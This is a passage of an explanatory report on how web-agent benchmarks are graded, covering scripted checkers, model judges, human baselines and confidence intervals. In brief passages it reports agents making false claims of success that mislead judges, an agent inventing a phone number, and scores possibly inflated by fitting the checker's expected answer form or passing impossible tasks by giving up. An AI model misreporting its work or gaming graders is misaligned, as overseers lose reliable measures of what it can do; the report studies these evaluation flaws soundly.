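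## Grading: scripted checkers, model judges and their errors

GPT-5.4's success rates of 93%, 33.5% and 6.5% came from three different model judges (language models that read and grade an agent's runs). Most developers use either a model judge or a scripted checker (a fixed program) because people are slow to read hundreds of long runs. Both methods can make enough errors to change a success rate by 10 points or more, and both can grade one agent more strictly than another.

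### How WebArena checks a task

WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, the code-sharing site GitLab, a map and an encyclopedia. Depending on the task, its checkers examine one or more of these:

- The agent's answer. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), 45 tasks require an exact match with a stored answer, and 176 only require the answer to include certain text. For some others, a language model makes the comparison.
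- The address of the page where the agent stopped.
- The website's contents or stored data. A program checks, for example, whether a new forum post exists.

ServiceNow, a software company that maintains a repaired version of the benchmark, gives an example from the map. The agent has to list certain airports, and the correct answer is Niagara Falls International Airport (New York, 14304) and Buffalo-Niagara International Airport (New York, 14225). A checker that passes any answer containing both names exactly as stored would grade these four answers as follows.

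| Agent's answer | Correct? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both names as stored | Yes | Pass |
| Both names, but "Buffalo Niagara" without the hyphen | Yes | Fail |
| Every airport in New York State | No | Pass |
| "Niagara Falls International Airport, but not Buffalo-Niagara International Airport" | No | Pass |

Checking stored data avoids wording problems, but it works only if each run starts from a clean website. Wei and colleagues found six successes in their own experiments that counted only because earlier runs had changed the site. They found no such case among the 37 WebArena runs they audited.

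### REAL: comparing the data before and after

*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, presents a benchmark built around this kind of check, with 112 tasks on imitations of 11 commercial websites, such as Omnizon (Amazon), Staynb (Airbnb) and GoMail (Gmail). The prices, messages and dates never change, so every agent gets the same tasks.

The sites keep their data in the browser. When the agent finishes, a program identifies what has changed since the start and checks the changes against a list of conditions, all of which must hold exactly. In one failed run on Omnizon, an agent that had to put two items in the basket clicked the wrong button for the second, checked out with only the first, and concluded that it had finished. The program can detect this mistake from the stored order, whatever the agent reports. For tasks that ask for information, a model judge compares the answer with criteria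 written for that task, and some tasks require both checks.

Researchers can also make these sites slow or faulty, which they can't do on a live website. For instance, they can make the ride-hailing site fail to find a driver. But the agent is already logged in and never faces a CAPTCHA, so REAL leaves out two obstacles that caused many failures on ClawBench.

Of the models that Garg and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 41.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 38.4%, a difference of three tasks. Both models are from early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the leading agents of late 2026 perform.

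### Correct runs marked as failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 public runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models labelled every run independently. People then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one the models disagreed on. The fail verdict was wrong for 23 of the 150 runs, or 15.3%.

| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts | Cause |
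|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | Checker rejected a completed task |
| AssistantBench (live websites) | 23 | 5 | Task no longer possible |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | Checker rejected a completed task |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 10 | Checker in eight runs, impossible task in two |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | |

In one WebArena run, the agent had to find which of the forum's top ten posts about books recommended a single book. It listed all five posts correctly but still failed. Five of 23 runs is 21.7%, but with so few runs the true share could be from about 10% to 42%.

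A larger audit puts it near the bottom of that range. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of this subset in four set-ups, and people reviewed every failure. The agent kept a written memory of its progress, and in two set-ups it also received guidance on how to do the task. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

| Set-up | According to the checker | After human review |
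|---|---|---|
| Memory, 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
| Memory and guidance, 15 steps | 49 | 61 |
| Memory, 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| Memory and guidance, 25 steps | 51 | 63 |

The review found that between 8% and 12% of the fail verdicts were wrong, and correcting them raised success rates by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Common causes were that the checker rejected correct answers in an unexpected format or missed changes that the agent had successfully made to a site. In other runs, the agent got a valid result but then ended the run in a way the checker did not accept. The reviewers overturned a verdict only when the record clearly showed the agent had met the requirements, so they may have left some wrong verdicts in place.

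These errors also affect comparisons between set-ups. According to the checker, an agent with memory alone completed six fewer tasks with 25 steps than with 15. After the review, the difference was one task.

### Wrong runs marked as successes

Both audits looked only at failed runs, so they could only raise the scores. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found errors that inflate scores. They estimate that flaws in WebArena's text matching overstate agents' performance by 5.2%. They recommend that such checkers guard against answers that contain the right text but negate it with "not", or that list every possibility.

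People have to grade successes as well as failures to find the net effect. AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection by Lù and others, contains human verdicts on 1,302 runs from five benchmarks, and Xue and colleagues reprint its main results. When WebArena's checker passed a run, people agreed 79% of the time. Combined with the success rates of the four models in the collection, this figure implies that the checker passed only about 54% of the runs people considered successful (its sensitivity) and about 9% of those they considered failures (its false-positive rate).

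On these runs, the checker therefore marked far more successes as failures than failures as successes. The same figures imply that about 24% of its fail verdicts were wrong, which is close to the 21.7% that Dong, Ma and colleagues found. The two results are not independent, because their 23 runs came from the same collection.

### WebArena-Verified and current scores

*WebArena Verified* describes a repaired version of the benchmark. Its developers reviewed all 812 tasks and clarified vague instructions. The agent now returns its answer in labelled fields, such as each airport's name, state and zip code in the airport task, and the checker compares these one by one instead of searching for matching text. For tasks that change a site, the checker examines the data on the server. With one baseline agent, these repairs reduced false negatives by about 11%.

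The agent must also report a status. In the original benchmark, "N/A" was the correct answer to any impossible task, so an agent that gave up easily could pass such tasks by luck. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena Verified* documentation, the agent now has to give a specific reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied". Zhu and colleagues describe a similar problem in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the correct response to many of them was to make no change.

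Even self-hosted tasks can become unusable. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results for only 789 of the 812 repaired tasks because the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 need was no longer available to download.

The table gives recent scores on the original benchmark, from the leaderboard Steel.dev's *WebArena*, and on two successors.

| Benchmark | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | WebTactix with DeepSeek v3.2 | 74.3% |
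| WebArena | OpAgent | 71.6% |
| WebArena | Claude Code with GBOX tools | 68.0% |
| WebArena | OpenAI's Operator | 58.1% |
| WebArena-Verified | NorthCUA Pro | 73.9% |
| WebArena-Pro | Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol; Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 62.3% |

The original GPT-4 agent scored about 14% in 2023, and the best systems are now close to the 78.2% that WebArena reported for people. Some of this progress may come from satisfying the checker. If the checker still passed only 54% of successful attempts, even a perfect agent would score 54%. The leading systems must therefore give answers in an accepted form much more often than the agents in AgentRewardBench did. Developers can learn that form by testing repeatedly on the same 812 tasks.

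NorthCUA's result, from November 2026, is better evidence of ability because the repaired checker is less sensitive to wording. According to the *NorthCUA Technical Report*, the agent completed 75.4% of tasks that involve finding information, 73.3% of those that involve changing a site and 71.7% of those that involve finding a particular page. If lenient text matching had produced much of the score, we would expect a larger lead on the information tasks.

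Kerboua and colleagues' best reported result on WebArena-Pro rose from 37.0% in their earlier summary to 62.3%, mostly because the later tests include coding agents.

### WebJudge's three steps

A scripted checker needs a known answer or access to the site's data. Most tests on live websites have neither, so they use a model judge. Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web. In the rental search from the first section, it would work like this:

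1. A language model reads the request and lists its key points: New York, two bedrooms, at least two bathrooms and at most $7,500.
2. The model describes each screenshot from the run and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those at or above a set score, such as the one that shows the price filter.
3. The model receives the request, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the run succeeded.

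WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's final message along with every screenshot, and false claims in the message often misled it. WebJudge therefore ignores the message. Autonomous Evaluation, another earlier method, reads the final screenshot but not the ones before it, so it can miss a filter that the agent set earlier. The table gives the average share of runs on which each judge agreed with people. WebVoyager's judge could not grade one of the six agents, so its averages cover the other five.

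| Judge | With GPT-4o | With o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebVoyager's judge | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| WebJudge | 83.6% | 85.7% |

WebJudge is expensive because it needs one model call per screenshot, and Operator's runs often had more than a hundred screenshots. Xue and colleagues therefore trained a small model to choose the screenshots, which reduced the calls to a larger model to two per run and raised agreement to 87.0%.

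Model judges can give different verdicts on the same input. An agent's success rate typically varied by about one point when WebJudge was repeated three times. Individual verdicts can vary more than the success rate, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Veritas* (2026) describes a test in which the model judge for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given identical input.

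### Grading one requirement at a time

Jang and colleagues found WebJudge's method unreliable on the long tasks in Odysseys. They instead gave the judge a rubric that lists the task's requirements and how to check each one. For example, in a search for a recipe, a cooking pot and a video, one requirement is that the recipe page shows both Parmesan and balsamic vinegar. The judge, a small Gemini model, reads the run once for each requirement.

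The researchers compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

**κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)**

Here *pₒ* is the share of runs on which the judge and the people agree, and *pₑ* is the share expected if each passed runs at random at their own overall rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The whole-run judge agreed with people on 75.2% of runs. The reported figures imply that the judge passed about 47% of the runs and people about 57%, so they would agree on 49.6% by chance. The judge's kappa is therefore (0.752 − 0.496) / (1 − 0.496), or 0.508.

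With rubrics, the judge agreed with people on 92.6% of runs, and kappa rose to 0.849. Most of the improvement came from recognizing successes. The whole-run judge marked as failures 30% of the runs that people considered successful, while the rubric judge did so for 3%. The reported figures imply that the false-positive rate fell less, from about 17% to about 13%.

This comparison somewhat favours rubrics, because the annotators also worked through the run requirement by requirement. Even a good rubric judge can't detect a requirement that the rubric omits. Still, the gap in kappa is large, and it makes sense that checking one fact in an 80-step run is easier for a model than judging the whole run at once.

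### When high agreement means little

Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ClawBench to compare each agent's run with a person's. The model received the agent's messages, actions, screenshots, video and network traffic. The researchers had adjusted its instructions on a separate set of runs, which brought its verdicts closer to people's.

Comparing whole runs can catch mistakes that a simple script would miss. In the unfinished skincare order, the shop's checkout page sent an early request with an empty address, which matched the pattern for the final order. A script that looked only for such a request would have passed the run, but the judge failed it. However, the judge passed a charity task even though its own explanation mentioned that the agent had made up a phone number.

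People also graded all 153 runs by two of the models.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the judge | 51 | 10 |
| Passed by people | 53 | 13 |
| Same verdict | 143 (93.5%) | 130 (85.0%) |
| Kappa | 0.85 | −0.08 |

The kappas are calculated here from the other figures. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge did well and did not favour its own model. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs and people passed 13, but they disagreed on all 23, so they had no passes in common. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with people on 140 of the 153 runs, more than the 130 on which this judge agreed with them.

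GPT-5.4 still scores low when people grade its runs, passing only 8.5% of them. But the judge's verdicts are useless for identifying which tasks it completed. Raw agreement of 85% can be respectable when about half the runs succeed, as with WebJudge and Operator, but it can be worthless when hardly any do.

NavEval, the judge that Dong and colleagues developed for WebRetriever, uses different evidence: the agent's actions, the last screenshot and the requests that the browser sent to the website, after a program has removed the irrelevant ones. A request can show exactly which filters the site applied, such as a maximum rent of 7500, even if no screenshot shows them.

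With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judging model for both, NavEval agreed with people on 91.2% of runs and WebJudge on 81.0%. As on ClawBench, raw agreement is a weak measure for agents that rarely succeed. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the basic navigation tasks is more informative, because people judged 37% of its runs successful. There, NavEval agreed with people 91.4% of the time and WebJudge 80.7%, so the additional evidence seems to help. However, NavEval was too lenient overall, giving all six agents success rates 1 to 5 percentage points higher than people did.

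### How judge errors change a success rate

The effect of a grader's errors depends on how often the agent really succeeds:

**observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate**

If a judge passes 90% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones, an agent that completes 30% of its tasks will have an observed success rate of 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 41%.

| True success rate | Observed success rate |
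|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 87% |

With these error rates, the judge overstates true success rates below 67%, because weaker agents have more failures for it to pass by mistake, and understates those above 67%, because stronger agents have more successes for it to miss. The errors also shrink differences between agents, so a true gap of 50 points, between 30% and 80%, becomes an observed gap of 35.

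In Odysseys, the whole-run judge gave strong models lower success rates than the more accurate rubric judge did, and weak models higher ones.

| Model | Whole-run judge | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.5% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 18.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.5% | 10.5% |

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

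**true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

Error rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. WebJudge with GPT-4o recognized about 93% of SeeAct's successes and 94% of Operator's, but it wrongly passed about 16% of SeeAct's failures and 37% of Operator's. We calculated these figures from the success and agreement rates that Xue and colleagues report. Operator's failures may have been harder to detect because they were often near misses, such as a search with one wrong filter.

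Operator's success rate was 71.8% when graded by WebJudge and 61.3% when graded by people. Correcting WebJudge's figure with its error rates on SeeAct's runs would give an estimate of 72%, which is no closer to the human figure. People therefore need to grade a sample of runs from the same agent, and do so again for each new version. This matters especially for agents like MolmoWeb 2, whose training rewarded runs that a model judge passed.

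High scores are uncertain for the same reason. If OpenAI's judge passed 37% of GPT-5.4's failed runs on Online-Mind2Web, as WebJudge did with Operator's, and passed every successful run, the observed 93% would imply a true success rate of 89%. If it instead rejected 6% of successful runs, the true rate would be about 99%.

### When the grader changes the ranking

If a grader has the same error rates for every agent, it shrinks the gaps between their measured success rates but keeps their order, as long as it passes successful runs more often than failed ones. The order can change only if the error rates differ between agents. Human verdicts from AgentRewardBench show that this happens. The table shows the success rates that four graders gave for the same WebArena runs, about 78 per model.

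| Model | People | WebArena's checker | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 52.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 46.2% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 44.9% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 30.3% | 14.5% |

GPT-4o scores 9 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL when people grade the runs, but 4 points lower when the checker does. Claude's lead over Qwen2.5-VL shrinks from 22 points (17 runs) under human grading to about one point (one run) under the checker, possibly because Qwen2.5-VL more often gave its answers in the expected form.

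Whether it runs on GPT-4o or o4-mini, WebJudge ranks the agents in the same order as human graders but changes the gaps between their scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap between the GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL agents almost disappears, and with o4-mini, Claude's lead over GPT-4o almost disappears. Grading errors can also widen a gap. On Online-Mind2Web, human graders put Operator 5 points ahead of Claude 3.7, while all three versions of WebJudge put it 10 to 12 points ahead.

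On Odysseys, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 3.5 points according to the whole-run judge but trails it by 2.5 points according to the rubrics. The rubric scores are more trustworthy, but Jang and colleagues checked them against human judgments only on runs by Opus 4.6. With 200 tasks, a lead of 2.5 points is five tasks, which is too few to establish which model is better, even with a perfect judge.

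## Human baselines: who was measured, on what and for how long

Developers often compare an agent's success rate with a human one, such as WebArena's 78.2%, which comes from five graduate students. Other human baselines come from crowd workers with dozens of hours of practice, or from people who helped write the tasks. These groups would probably score differently on the same test, so an agent can score above one human baseline and below another.

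### MiniWoB++: 77 practised workers

Humphreys and colleagues recruited 77 people through a crowdsourcing platform and paid them a fixed hourly rate to do the 104 MiniWoB++ tasks repeatedly. The workers recorded over 2.4 million attempts in about 6,300 hours. The average worker spent 82 hours and attempted each task about 300 times, taking about nine seconds per attempt. The workers improved with practice, so their scores probably describe people who already knew the tasks well.

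The agent, CC-Net, learned by reinforcement learning and from these workers' successful recordings, which were about 95% of the total. Besides the screen, it received a text list of the page's elements, which the workers did not need. Without that list, its performance fell by 75%.

The researchers report "human-level mean performance". Averaging their scores for individual tasks gives about 0.93 for both the workers and the agent, where 1 means success every time. The table shows the task-by-task differences that are lost in these averages.

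| Task | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find and delete a file in a text terminal | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Repeat a sequence of button presses | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Forward an email, with a freely worded instruction | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Click on moving items | 0.18 | 0.88 |

Most of the workers had never used a terminal and needed training before they did well, while the agent never learned the task. The agent failed to repeat the button presses because it looked at the screen only about twice a second and often missed a press. Network delays most likely caused the workers' low score on moving items. The agent's lead of 0.70 there offsets most of its deficit of 0.89 on the terminal task, so slow connections helped it reach "human level".

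The human average covers all 104 tasks, but Synapse and HTML-T5 were tested on smaller sets, so a fair comparison would need a new human average for those sets. Single tasks are easier to compare. For example, people scored 0.98 on the spinner task, which HTML-T5 almost always failed.

### WebArena: five graduate students

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, chose one task from each of 170 templates and asked five computer science graduate students to do them. The students received largely the same guidelines as the models and took 110 seconds per task on average. Their reported success rate of 78.24% corresponds to 133 of the 170 tasks. The standard error is about 3 points, excluding the uncertainty from testing only five people.

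Half of the failures came from misreading the task or leaving it unfinished. A student might give the travel distance instead of the travel time, report a customer's name without the email address, or fill in only part of a product form. In the other half, the students strayed further from the task.

*WebATLAS* (2025) instead concludes from the 78% human success rate that many WebArena tasks "cannot be performed". Zhou and colleagues' account gives little support for this. The students correctly identified every impossible task in the sample, and at least half of their failures were on tasks they had misread or left incomplete. Later repairs showed that some WebArena tasks were faulty, but the human failure rate does not measure how many.

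People who know the sites do better. For *VideoWebArena* (2024), three of the authors tried 74 tasks from WebArena and VisualWebArena. One person did each task after a tutorial and another did it without. They completed 93.1% of the WebArena tasks with tutorials and 82.6% without, and 88.6% of the VisualWebArena tasks with tutorials and 72.7% without. These gaps of 10 to 16 points are large, though the sample is small and the testers worked on the project.

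The main human success rate for VisualWebArena is higher, at 88.7%. According to *VisualWebArena* (2024), seven college students did 230 tasks, one from each template. Several had helped write tasks, but none attempted a task they had written. One student put an item in the shopping basket instead of on the wish list. Others gave up after looking for a particular picture for five to ten minutes, assuming the task was impossible. Many also stopped before checking every page for the cheapest product. An agent that kept searching could beat people at tasks like these without being better at using websites in general.

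### An agent that scores 80.4%

*cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the Japanese company NEC that completed 80.4% of the WebArena tasks that people had done. The paper counts 179 such tasks, not 170. On 179 tasks, the agent's 80.4% is 144 successes and the human rate of 78.2% would be 140, so the agent leads by four tasks, which could easily be due to chance. A simpler version of the agent, which did not compare several candidate actions before each step or split up long tasks, completed 137, which would put it just below human level.

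The grading may also have favoured the agent. Three annotators checked every automatic verdict on its runs by hand, and the agent had received clarifications about the expected form of the answers. Both steps are sensible, but a fair comparison would also apply them to the students' runs, and Oyamada and colleagues instead use the human figure published in 2023. In Gan and colleagues' audit, human review alone raised GPT-5.5's success rates by more than this agent's lead over the students.

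Comparing an agent's score on the full benchmark with the human rate of 78.2%, by contrast, makes the agent look a few points further behind people than it is. Developers usually report an agent's success rate on all 812 tasks, but the tasks that people did seem to be slightly easier. Oyamada and colleagues, whose own agent completed 75.7% of the full set, calculate that OpAgent's success rate rises from 71.6% on the full set to 74.9% on the human tasks.

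### Benchmarks without a human success rate

Several of the best-known tests have no reported human success rate. Gur and colleagues did not measure human performance on the three websites they used to test WebAgent. In the original Mind2Web, agents are graded against recorded human actions, so the people who performed those actions are correct by definition. Another person graded the same way would lose points for taking a different valid route, just as agents do.

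Online-Mind2Web has human step counts but no human success rate, so we don't know whether the 93% and 97% that OpenAI and Browser Use report are above or below what people achieve. People might well misread a few of the tasks, as they did on WebArena.

A recording of one person completing a task, as in ClawBench, proves that the task is possible but does not show how often people complete it. Yuan and colleagues got similar assurance without involving people. They had an agent replay the intended solution to each of 1,260 generated tasks in a browser and kept the 934 tasks that passed.

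### Long searches, with and without a time limit

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 tasks that require long searches across several websites. In its human study, seven people worked on 30 randomly chosen tasks, and three people attempted each one. They took 18 minutes and visited about 110 pages per task on average. They could stop after an hour, or earlier if they saw no clear way to finish.

The average success rate was 54%, but 83% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the three people, so most of the tasks were possible. The most common human error was to break one of the task's conditions, as when someone listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, among American institutions. On one search for news articles, every participant missed a detail that most of the agents handled correctly.

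The best agent, OpenAI's Deep Research, completed 28% of the tasks in about eight minutes each. The developers put this at 50% to 70% of human performance. The lower figure comes from full successes (28% against 54%) and the higher one from partial scores (54% against 79%). The same automatic judges graded people and agents, but the agents' results cover 120 tasks and the human results only 30 of them.

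*VeriWeb* (VeriGUI Team, 2025) treats human performance on its 302 research tasks as close to 100%, because people wrote all the reference answers. But for each answer, one annotator worked for one to two hours, two review teams checked the result, the annotator revised it, and another reviewer gave final approval. One person working alone or under a time limit would presumably make more mistakes.

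The developers then gave five other people 50 of the tasks, with 12 minutes per task, about as long as a typical deep research agent takes. The five people completed none of the tasks. The table gives the average share of the required items that people and two agents got right.

| Difficulty | People, 12 minutes | OpenAI o3, deep research | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 47% | 75% | 78% |
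| Level 2 | 40% | 63% | 31% |
| Level 3 | 15% | 8% | 16% |
| Level 4 | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Level 5 | 1% | 0% | 3% |

This is weak evidence that the agents are better researchers. The developers defined the levels by how well agents had done, so Level 1 contains only tasks that some agent had already completed. The 12-minute limit also made success almost impossible for people. The original recordings average 272 steps, so a person would have to click or press a key every 2.6 seconds to finish in time, with no time to read. The recording rules banned the browser's find function, which added some steps, but even half as many would leave little time. The result does show that an agent can find more than a person in the same few minutes on tasks like these.

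### First and second attempts, on normal and disturbed pages

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) separates the effect of familiarity from the effect of problems on the page. The team built 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites, including imitations of Amazon, Gmail and Reddit. Each task has a normal version and a disturbed version with the same goal. A disturbance might be a slow connection, a near-identical decoy product, or a false message that the site has saved a change. A competent user can notice the problem and work around it.

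Four research collaborators, paid as research assistants, did 140 of the tasks, spread evenly over the websites and difficulty levels. No one worked on a website they had designed, and different people did the normal and disturbed versions of each task. Each person attempted a task twice, the second time immediately after the researchers had reset the site. A program graded both human and agent runs by checking the website's stored data.

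| | Normal pages | Disturbed pages | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first attempt | 76.4% | 66.4% | −10.0 |
| People, second attempt | 80.7% | 75.0% | −5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | −27.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | −26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | −22.9 |

Yin and colleagues stress that agents lost three to five times as many points to the disturbances as people did on their second attempt. People's first attempt is the fairer comparison because the agents had no memory of earlier runs. On that basis, the six main agents still lost about two to three times as many points as people did. The agents' rates appear to cover all 519 tasks and the human rates only 140, so the small gap between people and Gemini on normal pages is less reliable than the much larger gap on disturbed ones.

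People were especially good at tasks where they had to check the result, such as by noticing a false confirmation. On those tasks, their success rate on the first attempt fell from 95% to 85%, a difference of two tasks, while the agents' rates fell by 25 to 39 points. The disturbances mostly gave people extra work. The median number of clicks, keystrokes and other browser events on a first attempt rose by 27%, and the median time rose from 76 to 82 seconds. Repeating a task cut the time by more than half.

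The four people completed 88.6%, 82.9%, 74.3% and 60.0% of their normal tasks on the first attempt, although they did not all do the same tasks. Gemini's 72.1% is below their average but above the lowest of the four scores.

To check how stable the human results were, four more people repeated 35 of the task versions. Their result, pass or fail, matched the original person's 24 times, or 69%. If both groups passed about 78% of the time, chance alone would produce agreement on about 66%. The 69% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 35 pairs, but it suggests that many human failures were individual slips rather than signs of a hard or broken task.

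### How the choice of people and conditions moves the baseline

The expertise that human participants need depends on the task. *WebGames* (2025) consists of short browser challenges that need no special knowledge. Its developers paid 20 British crowd workers, who rated their own web skills as good, £18 each for about 80 minutes. They averaged 95.7%, and several completed every challenge. *WebDS* (2025) tests data analysis with material from the web, so its developers recruited six people with data science experience, who completed 90% of the tasks. The average web user would probably have done much worse.

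None of these studies varied the pay, so its effect on human performance is unknown. A fixed fee for a set of tasks gives people a reason to hurry that an hourly wage does not, and neither rewards them for checking their answers.

In an invented example, a web agent completes 14 of 20 tasks (70%) on a property website. Three people try the same tasks: a newcomer completes 10, an occasional user 13, and a letting agent who uses the site every day 18. On a second attempt they complete 14, 16 and 19. With a limit of two minutes per task, they would have completed 6, 9 and 15.

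| Human baseline | Success rate | The agent, at 70%, is |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 50% | Above |
| Daily user | 90% | Below |
| Average of the three | 68% | Above |
| Average, second attempt | 82% | Below |
| Average, two-minute limit | 50% | Above |
| At least one of the three succeeds | 95% | Below |

Grading can also change how agents compare with people. If a checker rejected a fifth of people's correct answers because of their wording, the human average on the first attempt would fall from 68% to 55%. An agent whose developers had taught it the expected form would avoid these rejections, so a near-tie would look like a clear win for the agent.

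The best baseline depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to hand a letting agent's work to a web agent needs the daily user's 90% as the baseline. Someone who has never used the site might be better off with the web agent. The 95% is mainly useful for checking that the tasks are possible, and a fair comparison with it would also give the web agent three attempts.

### What developers should report, and the cost

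*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that includes human baselines. The researchers wrote it with 23 experts for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but note that much of it applies to other fields. Under the standard, a report should say who the people were and how the testers recruited them, give statistics on their performance, explain how their test differed from the AI's, and describe how the testers obtained the performance. For web tasks, the last item would include time limits, pay and practice.

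McCaslin and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by K. Wei and others on the common fault of claiming that a model scores above the human average without defining how expert those humans were. Developers do not yet follow the standard consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models against the standard and found many of the recommended details in only some of the reports, and a few in none.

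The main objection to larger human baselines is the time and effort required. Yin and colleagues considered it impractical to record people on all 519 tasks, and Mind2Web 2 used only 30 tasks to limit the participants' workload. This objection is fairly weak for short tasks. At 110 seconds each, one person could do all 812 WebArena tasks in about 25 hours, and three people per task would take about 75 hours in total. Even for Mind2Web 2, having three people do each of the 130 tasks would take about 120 hours in total, compared with 1,000 hours or more to build the benchmark. Recruiting people and checking their work would add to these figures.

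The objection is stronger for tasks like VeriWeb's. Recording three people per task would cost about $45,000 before any review, at the $50 its developers paid for each original recording. On live websites, developers would also have to repeat part of the work as the sites changed. A random sample with several people per task, as in Mind2Web 2, is a reasonable compromise if developers also report the agent's success rate on the same sample. If even that is too expensive, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to explain why they have no human baseline and to offer another comparison.

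## What a single success rate leaves out

Even with a reliable grader and a fair human baseline, a success rate is an average over one set of tasks, using one scaffold and usually one run. It also leaves out what the runs cost and what else the agent did. Researchers have measured the effects of most of these omissions, and some are large enough to change which agent looks better.

### How far chance can move the rate

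WebAgent completed 13 of its 20 rental searches, or 65%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. If researchers kept drawing new sets of tasks and calculating the interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The simplest version adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

***p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)**

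Operator's 61.3% success rate on 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks has a standard error of √(0.613 × 0.387/300), or 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 56% to 67%.

This formula is unreliable for samples as small as 20. The Wilson interval works better, with *z* = 1.96:

**(*p* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*N*)**

For WebAgent, the centre of the interval is (0.65 + 0.096)/1.192, or 62.6%, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0114 + 0.0024)/1.192, or 19.3 points. The interval runs from about 43% to 82%, so WebAgent's true failure rate on such searches might be more than half or less than one in five.

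Few developers report these intervals. One exception is *EmailBench* (2026), which tests agents on 206 office email tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 33.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 29.6%. The formula gives intervals of 27% to 40% and 24% to 36%, so these results don't show which model is better.

Two agents that attempt the same tasks can be compared more precisely. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, use McNemar's test, which ignores every task on which two agents had the same outcome:

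**χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)**

Here *b* is the number of tasks that only the first agent completed, and *c* is the number that only the second completed. If the agents were equally good, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* lists WebArena-Verified success rates for six OpenAI and Anthropic models, ranging from 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 71.6% for GPT-6 Astra. If those two models each attempted all 812 tasks, the gap between them is 30 tasks. McNemar's test would find that gap significant at the 5% level only if one model succeeded and the other failed on fewer than about 234 tasks (30²/3.84). Readers can't calculate that number from the success rates, which is a good reason for developers to publish their results task by task.

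These calculations also assume that tasks are independent, but many WebArena tasks share a template. In the extreme case where an agent always completes all or none of the tasks from a template, the 812 tasks give only about as much information as 200 independent ones. The margin for a 70% success rate would double, from about 3 points to 6. These intervals also don't account for judge errors, which can shift the whole range.

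### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent can also get a different result when it runs the same tasks again. If its attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed is *p*^*k*. An agent that pays a monthly bill correctly 95% of the time would then have a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of getting through a year without a mistake.

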